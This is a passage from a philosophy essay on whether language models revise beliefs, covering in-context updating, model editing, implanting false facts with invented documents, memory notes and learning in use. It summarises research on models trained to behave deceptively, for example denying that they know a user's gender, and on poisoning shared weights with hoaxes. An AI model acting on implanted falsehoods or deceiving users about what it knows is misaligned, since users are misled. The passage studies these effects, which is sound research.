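Suppose Irene's model would give odds of 1 to 81 on Cole against Alder without the news report, and that *w* is 0.5. The old odds then count as 1 to 9. If the report multiplies them by 90, the model ends up with odds of 10 to 1 on Cole. If it had started with no preference, it would have ended up at 90 to 1. The old opinion lowers the new odds, and in this sense it survives.

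But old opinions should keep some influence in this way. Under Bayes' rule, *w* is 1, and the example would come out at 90 to 81, barely better than even. The nine models kept less of their old answers than the rule requires. Arithmetic may be a poor guide to elections, and the strength of the push matters as much as *w*. Still, the continuing influence of an old opinion doesn't show that a model has failed to change its mind.

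We would have better evidence that the model kept its old belief if the old answer affected the rest of what it wrote for Irene. For example, it might tell her that Cole was mayor but begin her letter "Dear Mayor Alder", or plan her objection to the bus lane around Alder's policies. We would then call it an in-between case, like the woman who knows that she has moved the kitchen bin but keeps opening the old cupboard. Irene's model makes no such mistakes. After she pastes in the report, the old answer affects nothing that the model tells her, so an interpretationist has no reason to say that it still believes Alder is mayor.

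A representationalist may find this harder, because the weights that produced "Alder" have not changed and whatever they store about her can be used again. But on that account a representation is a belief only if it plays the right part in reasoning and action. During Irene's conversation, the stored information might help the model answer a question about who held the office last year, but it no longer leads the model to conclude anything about who is mayor now.

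### Does the model only suppose that Cole won?

Another reason to deny that the model changed its mind is that it may be treating the report as a premise for the conversation, as it would if Irene had asked for a story about a Mayor Cole. It would then reason correctly from a supposition and return to its real opinion when the supposition ended, without having revised that opinion.

We can test whether the model believes the report or is only supposing it by adding more evidence. This is a better test than checking its reasoning, because we also reason correctly from things we merely suppose. Say Irene pastes in a second report, which says that a recount has overturned the result and that Alder remains mayor. If the model believed the first report, it should now change its answer or at least become unsure. If Irene had said "Assume for this exercise that Cole won", it should keep assuming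 so despite the recount. Li and colleagues similarly tested models' predictions about coins by adding new tosses and repeating the question. We can also ask the model to set any exercise aside and say who the mayor is. A model that was only supposing should step out of the supposition, as a novelist can step out of her story.

A developer's instructions make the test harder. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to comply with US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. These events came too late to be included in the training of another model, Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) therefore describes them briefly and states that the model knows about them "only from this notice". It also instructs the model to confirm the suspension rather than deny it if a user asks.

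An obedient model will say that access was suspended whether or not it believes this, so the statement is weak evidence of belief. But Anthropic also tells the model that things may have changed since, and that it should check for newer information when it can search. Someone who was only supposing that access had been suspended would have no reason to check. If the model looks for later news and changes its account accordingly, it is treating the notice as people treat something they have learned, rather than a premise.

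So the suggestion that the model is only supposing is a claim about particular cases, which we can test. It gives no general reason to think that everything a model takes from its context is supposition. The answer's disappearance when the conversation ends doesn't support the critic either, because the woman with amnesia lost her opinion about Cole just as completely and had not been pretending.

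### Is it enough that the model learned in training?

Someone who thinks a model's beliefs are in its weights might instead point to training, when the weights changed constantly. If early training text named one mayor and later text named another, the network would have come to favour the later name. The stored opinion that Alder is mayor therefore came from a process that could revise it, which might make it a belief even though that process has stopped.

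Helton's requirement doesn't allow this, because it concerns what the believer can do now. Sheryl could change her mind about the market until the day of her lesion, but on Helton's view that earlier ability does not make her later state a belief. The possibility that developers could retrain the model doesn't meet the requirement either. Helton does not count an ability that someone would gain from Mandarin lessons as a present one, and retraining a network looks more like taking those lessons than like reading the text. The believer must also do the revising, but in retraining the developers choose the data, run the training and decide when to stop. Whether a later round of training could still count as the model's own change of mind is a separate question from whether the released model can revise anything in June.

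It is also doubtful that all learning in training is a response to evidence. Cappelen and Dever warn against saying that a model knows the capital of Mongolia because its training text told it. They argue that the network doesn't understand English at that stage, so the text can't tell it anything. This is clearly right at the beginning of training, when the network produces gibberish, but less clearly so near the end, when the network may already know what a mayor is before it encounters the name Alder. At some point in between, the network may start to learn from text rather than just being adjusted by it, but nobody has shown when.

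Training still matters. Being born and going to school give people the ability to revise their beliefs, though neither is itself a revision. Similarly, training may have given Irene's model the ability to read a report, judge its source and draw conclusions about a bus lane. The model still has that ability after release and uses it without any change in its weights. Helton's condition is about this kind of present skill. But a stored answer isn't revisable now just because it could change during training.

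### Which believers does the argument reach?

The fixed-weights argument is strongest against the bare model. Irene's conversation does not change the bare model, so if we attribute to it the opinion that Alder is mayor, it has not weakened, suspended or dropped that opinion, and it can't. A defender could say that its opinion was always that Alder is mayor unless there is a credible report to the contrary, which Cole's victory does not refute. But conditional opinions can be mistaken too. If the local newspaper began inventing election results, a person would learn to trust it less, while the bare model would go on giving its reports the same weight in every new conversation. We could add a warning about the newspaper to the context, and the model might respond sensibly, but its response would again depend partly on the conversation. The bare model is best compared to the imaginary Bayesian's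 plan without her evidence, because it specifies what to think in each situation but is not itself in any of them.

If each conversation is a believer, the argument fails at step 2. Irene's first conversation gets its opening opinion from the weights and its later one from the weights and the report together. It changes its mind for a good reason while it still has the evidence. Her second conversation is a new believer that never saw the report, so it has not forgotten anything. On this view, a conversation can also hold a belief that nobody challenges, such as that Paris is the capital of France, provided that the model would respond properly to good evidence against it in that conversation.

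A character, such as the helpful assistant, can revise its opinions in the same way if we take it to exist within one conversation. If it is supposed to be a single believer across all conversations, Irene changes its mind in one conversation and leaves it unchanged in the others. The argument does not show that such a character has no beliefs, since it can still revise them within a conversation.

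The argument applies least to the whole system, because the weights are only one of its parts. According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), a model that learned from a fixed dataset will not automatically know an election result, but it can find one by searching the web. The company gave two models with web search more than 600 questions about the US midterm elections. Claude Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 95%, though the test did not measure whether they answered correctly. If Irene's chatbot had searched in her second conversation, it would probably have found Cole's name on the town's website, although its weights still favoured Alder. It would have found the answer again rather than remembered it. To learn what such a system can revise, we have to look at what it can find and store as well as at its weights.

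## Does retraining a model, or giving it memory, amount to revising its beliefs?

For Irene's chatbot to say "Cole" tomorrow without searching again, some change has to outlast today's conversation. Developers could edit the model's weights directly or train it further. The software could store a note and add it to the context of later conversations. Or the system could keep adjusting its own weights while people use it. Any of these could give Irene the right answer. But nobody would say that an encyclopedia had changed its mind because a new edition named the right mayor, so the right answer alone doesn't show that the chatbot has revised a belief.

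### Editing a single fact

In model editing, a developer specifies a fact and an algorithm changes some of the weights until the model states it. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) reports tests of this on networks with about 100 million weights. The networks gave consistent answers to paraphrases of a question less than 70% of the time, so there was often no stable opinion to edit. Methods that worked for one edit did much worse on several edits in a row.

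Suppose a model says that the chemist Clara Weiss (an invented person) was born in Vienna, and developers edit it to say Toronto. Many of its other opinions about her should change too, but not all of them:

| What the model said before | What should happen after the edit |
|---|---|
| She was born in Austria | Replace it with Canada |
| Vienna is the birthplace of at least one chemist called Weiss | Drop it, unless there is another one |
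| She is not a Canadian citizen | Probably drop it, since Canada gives citizenship to nearly everyone born there |
| Her first language was German | Become somewhat less confident |
| Her parents lived in Vienna when she was born | Become much less confident, though they may have been travelling |
| She studied polymers | Keep it |
| Vienna is in Austria | Keep it |

The rows about citizenship, language and her parents require probabilities. Suppose the model thinks that someone like Weiss has a 90% chance of being Canadian if she was born in Toronto and a 5% chance if she was born in Vienna. If the edit raises its credence in Toronto from 0.02 to 0.95, its credence that she is Canadian should rise from

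$$0.02 \times 0.90 + 0.98 \times 0.05 \approx 0.07$$

to

$$0.95 \times 0.90 + 0.05 \times 0.05 \approx 0.86$$

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) describes twelve problems with editing a model's beliefs. One is that we rarely know the right probabilities. Learning that a new species is a vertebrate should affect how likely we think it is to be venomous, but experts may disagree about how much. The right change also depends on what the model already believes. Some edits leave several possibilities open. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, they might both be American or both Canadian. Other edits, such as making the model believe that the moon is made of cheese, have consequences that nobody could list.

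An edit also comes without a source. The algorithm might receive only the words "The Space Needle is in" and the new ending "London". A person who heard this would want to know who said so, and would probably not believe it.

Hase and colleagues also question whether there is a belief to edit. If a model imitates many different authors, it is unclear whose opinion the edit changes. If it is more like a database, any contradictions in it are the developers' responsibility. Even a model that has beliefs may express its confidence both through the probability it assigns to a word and through phrases like "I am 80% sure", and an edit may change one without changing the other.

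### How far do edits spread?

To find out exactly what an edit should change, Hase and colleagues created an artificial world in which they knew all the probabilities. They based it on 100,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and made some facts depend on others. For example, citizenship depended on birthplace, and occupation on education. They trained a network with 83 million weights on text about this world, then edited the network. For each edit, they calculated what an ideal Bayesian reasoner would believe after seeing the same text and the new fact.

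In one case, the researchers changed the university Grace Stone Coates had attended. In the artificial world, graduates of her new university tend to go into politics, so the ideal reasoner changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The network learned the name of the university but did not draw this conclusion, or even accept the sentence saying that the new claim about her university was true.

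When an edit should have changed the answer to a related question, the network stated the edited fact correctly 100% of the time but answered the related question correctly only 1% of the time. The edits hardly changed its answers about other people, but they also had almost none of the consequences that a change of belief should have. The network was tiny, and even before the edits it seemed not to understand words like "not" and "and", so a larger model might do better.

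An edit may also leave the old fact recoverable. Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, used five editing methods on three models with between 1.5 and 8 billion weights. One edit, for example, changed a player's position from quarterback to midfielder. They then used 1,000 edited facts to train a prefix that would bring back the old answers when placed before a question, and tested it on 1,000 others. The best kind of prefix, made of numbers fed directly into the network, restored the original answer for about 80% of the facts. A prefix made of ordinary text restored 49%.

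People also remember what they used to think, so a model can keep the old information without keeping the old belief. But a person who has changed her mind about a footballer's position would not change it back on hearing words that gave her no reason to. Baser and colleagues' results therefore suggest that many edits suppress the old answer rather than replace the old belief.

### Implanting false facts with invented documents

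Developers can also change what a model says by training it on many documents that take a new claim for granted, a method called synthetic document fine-tuning. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Believe It or Not*. One of their false claims was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). They had a language model write articles, textbooks and other documents as if this were true, then trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of them mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They compared the result with AlphaEdit, a leading editing method, and with a prompt that tried to convince the model.

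They measured how deeply the model believed a claim in three ways. First, they checked whether it used the claim in other tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget (hotter ovens wear out sooner). Second, they checked whether it kept the claim under challenge, for example when they told it that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles, or when another model argued with it for four turns. Third, they used probes to test whether its activations represented the claim as true.

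AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. The prompted model used the false claims in other tasks, and ordinary probes often classified the claims as true, but the model tended to abandon them when challenged. The model trained on invented documents usually passed all three kinds of test. In a similar experiment with Qwen3-32B, giving the model more time to reason made almost no difference.

Training was less successful at implanting the least plausible claims. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law is an in-between case of belief, because it used that law in physics problems but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text. Slocum and colleagues also trained stricter probes on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from truths. These detected most of the falsehoods, but missed all the invented events set after the model's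 original training data ended and three of the five set shortly before. Even where the probes succeeded, they may have detected something other than disbelief, since the invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages.

Slocum and colleagues treat resistance to argument as a sign of real belief, while Helton requires that a believer be able to give way to good evidence. A model that still says 450°F after four turns of argument might have a firm belief, or it might be unable to respond to evidence, like Sheryl with her farmers' market. Firmness would be reasonable here, because the model has seen thousands of documents supporting its answer and only one opponent disputes it. We could distinguish the two by giving the model evidence that should outweigh even those documents, such as careful records from hundreds of test bakes.

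*Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) later reported a side effect of training Qwen3-14B on invented documents about AI systems with unusual habits, such as promoting themselves. In tests of whether the model took various people and companies to be real, the probability it gave for Harry Potter rose from 1% to 55%, although the documents had nothing to do with him. A person who wrongly comes to believe that one company exists does not usually start believing that unrelated fictional characters exist too.

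The damage was smaller when Nutter and colleagues used a method they call grafting, in which they trained the base model on the documents and then added the resulting weight changes to the finished chatbot. The grafted model gave Harry Potter a 25% chance of being real, and believed in the documents' invented companies and people at least as strongly as the other model did.

Training can also produce a habit of speech without a belief. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, point out that a model trained to say the sky is green might sincerely believe it or might have learned a reflex. They examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to behave deceptively, and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. They then trained their own models to assume, for example, that the user was a woman, but to deny knowing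 this. When a user asked one of these models to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it chose the feminine "allée" and cited the user's gender in its written reasoning. A reflex for answering direct questions about gender would not explain this choice.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in the voice of each of several historical characters. The researchers had each model assert something its character would have believed, then told it that many experts disagreed. The models defended the claim only 14% of the time. After more thorough character training, they defended such claims 62% of the time, and their internal representations of the claims shifted further towards true, though still not far. Knowing that developers have changed a model's weights therefore tells us little about whether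 they have changed its beliefs.

### Teaching, persuasion and brain surgery

Helton requires believers to revise their beliefs themselves, and what engineers do to a model can look more like surgery than like a change of mind. But other people influence most of what we learn. A teacher chooses the textbook, and her pupil still changes his own mind when he learns why whales are not fish, because he responds to her reasons and would have been less convinced by worse ones. A surgeon who could rewire his brain would produce the same belief without giving him any reasons. Persuasion can resemble teaching or surgery, depending on whether the speaker relies on evidence or on repetition and charm.

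One test of whether a change in a model's weights amounts to revising a belief is whether the change depends on how good the evidence was. Model editing fails this test because the algorithm takes no evidence as input. It can make a model output that the Space Needle is in London as easily as that it is in Seattle.

Training on invented documents is a harder case. Slocum and colleagues used the same method for every fact, but plausible events took hold more deeply than a new law of gravity, as we would expect if the model's existing opinions affected what it accepted. Hase and colleagues also mention evidence that during fine-tuning, models sometimes learn more from sources that have proved reliable. But they doubt that training a model to predict text would teach it to revise beliefs, because the text is fixed. Nutter and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Mayne and others of how models fail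 to learn negations in training. If documents *denying* that cakes bake at 450°F can make a model more inclined to say that they do, the model is not weighing what it reads as evidence.

Training a model on invented documents seems to me most like exposing people to propaganda. People who absorb propaganda come to believe it, and the beliefs are their own, but they formed them in response to repetition as well as reasons.

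In grafting, developers work out the change on the base model and add it to the finished chatbot, which never processes the documents. Yet the resulting opinion is at least as strong. This shows that how well a belief works is separate from how it arrived. A grafted opinion could still meet Helton's test if the model would give it up when shown good evidence against it, just as a person could acquire a real belief from a bang on the head. But the grafting itself would not count as the model revising its old opinion.

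### Is the retrained model the same believer?

A change of mind also needs one believer who holds first the old opinion and then the new one. If a model is a mathematical function, as Chalmers says, then strictly speaking nobody can retrain it, because a function that gives different outputs is a different function. Anyone who says that a model changed its mind through retraining must be referring to something that can survive a change of weights, as a person survives changes in her brain.

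It is easy to accept that a model remains the same believer when developers edit one fact and leave everything else alone. It is harder to accept after the Harry Potter training, which also made the model's preferences among 500 unrelated items about half as strong. But a person can remain the same person through large changes in opinions and tastes, and it would be odd to require more continuity from a model.

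Models, unlike people, can be copied, which makes it harder to say whether retraining one changes its mind. Suppose a company retrains Irene's model on news of Cole's victory but keeps the old version running for some customers. One version now says "Cole" and the other still says "Alder". Both come from the model that said "Alder" in March, but the unchanged version is surely the better candidate for being that model, so it would be misleading to say that the original believer had changed its mind.

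We could say instead that the company's *line* of models changed its mind. We talk about newspapers this way. A paper with a new editor may turn against a minister it used to support, though no one who works there has changed their opinion. This is a reasonable way to talk, but the believer is then the line of models, which is quite unlike the model Irene is talking to.

### Is reading a note remembering?

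Storing notes for a model to use does not change its weights. ChatGPT already had saved memories when it also began drawing on users' past conversations in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. The early saved memories were not very coherent. Thurrott, a technology news site, quotes OpenAI as saying that they often became stale and could contradict one another.

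In June 2026, OpenAI released a new version of "dreaming", a background process that automatically updates the notes, partly to keep them current. In OpenAI's example, a user is planning a birthday party for next Saturday. The day after the party, the note is out of date, although nobody has said anything new about it. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, the system's accuracy over time rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026.

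In May 2026, Anthropic announced a similar feature for agents, models that carry out longer tasks with tools. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and stored memories for patterns and curates the memories. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026), it is meant to help agents identify recurring mistakes.

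These processes do some of what belief revision requires. If a system replaces "the party is next Saturday" with "the party was last Saturday", it has corrected an outdated opinion for a good reason, without an engineer deciding that it should. If we treat the whole system as the believer, it seems fair to say that it revised its belief.

It is less clear that the system *remembers* the party when it reads the note. Andy Clark and David Chalmers discussed a similar case in 1998. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to go to a museum, he looks up the address and sets off. Clark and Chalmers argued that he believed the museum was at that address even before he looked, just as other people believe things they are not thinking about. They pointed out that he always has the notebook with him, consults it easily, trusts what he reads in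 it, and wrote each entry because he accepted it at the time.

A chatbot's notes can meet similar conditions, since the system wrote them itself and its software adds them to the context automatically. The main difficulty is that the model has to interpret each note again. When it reads "Cole is mayor" in a new conversation, it cannot otherwise recall the conversation the note came from and has to decide whether to rely on it, which seems more like hearing the news from someone else than remembering it.

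One could test this by checking whether a model treats its own notes differently from the same sentences written by a stranger. It might, since in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment Gemma stuck more firmly to a visible answer only when that answer was presented as its own. The experiment involved choices about the latitude of cities, so it doesn't establish that chatbots trust their own notes in general, but the same method would work for notes.

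The answer also depends on what counts as the believer. If each conversation is a separate believer, an earlier conversation is telling Irene's new one about Cole. If the whole system is the believer, it is using information it stored for itself, which we can naturally call "remembering."

A note can also omit the evidence for a claim. "Cole is mayor" doesn't record whether the chatbot learned this from an official result or from a joke. If another user of the same account later says that Alder won a recount, the model has little basis for deciding whom to believe. People forget their sources too, but a system could easily store the source and date with each claim, which would help it revise the claim sensibly.

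Users can also change the notes. The Decoder reports that they can open a summary of what ChatGPT remembers and correct it, or tell ChatGPT not to mention something again. If Irene corrects a mistake about her own job, she gives the system good evidence, since she knows where she works. Deleting a note may not make the system forget something, because, according to OpenAI, the same information may remain in old chats, files and connected apps.

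### Learning while in use

Some research systems change their own weights after release. In 2025, researchers at MIT described SEAL, in which a model reads a passage, writes study notes on it, and trains on those notes. Reinforcement learning rewards it for writing notes that later help it answer questions without the passage. Google researchers had earlier described Titans, a design in which part of the network changes its weights while it reads, with larger changes when the text is surprising.

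Such systems come closer than ordinary retraining to changing their own minds, because no engineer chooses each new opinion. SEAL's notes also let the model work out what follows from a passage before learning it. If it read that Weiss was born in Toronto, it could write down that she was probably a Canadian citizen and train on that too. But as SEAL learned new passages, it gradually got worse at answering questions about earlier ones, the same trouble with repeated changes that researchers found in 2021.

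A chatbot can also learn automatically without responding to evidence. If Irene's chatbot adjusted its weights to fit whatever people pasted in, it would learn from her newspaper report that Cole had won, and just as readily from a neighbour's hoax that he had resigned. Since all its users share the same weights, the hoax could then affect the answers Irene gets. To revise its opinion about the mayor, rather than just adopt the latest claim, the chatbot would have to judge the two reports before learning from either.
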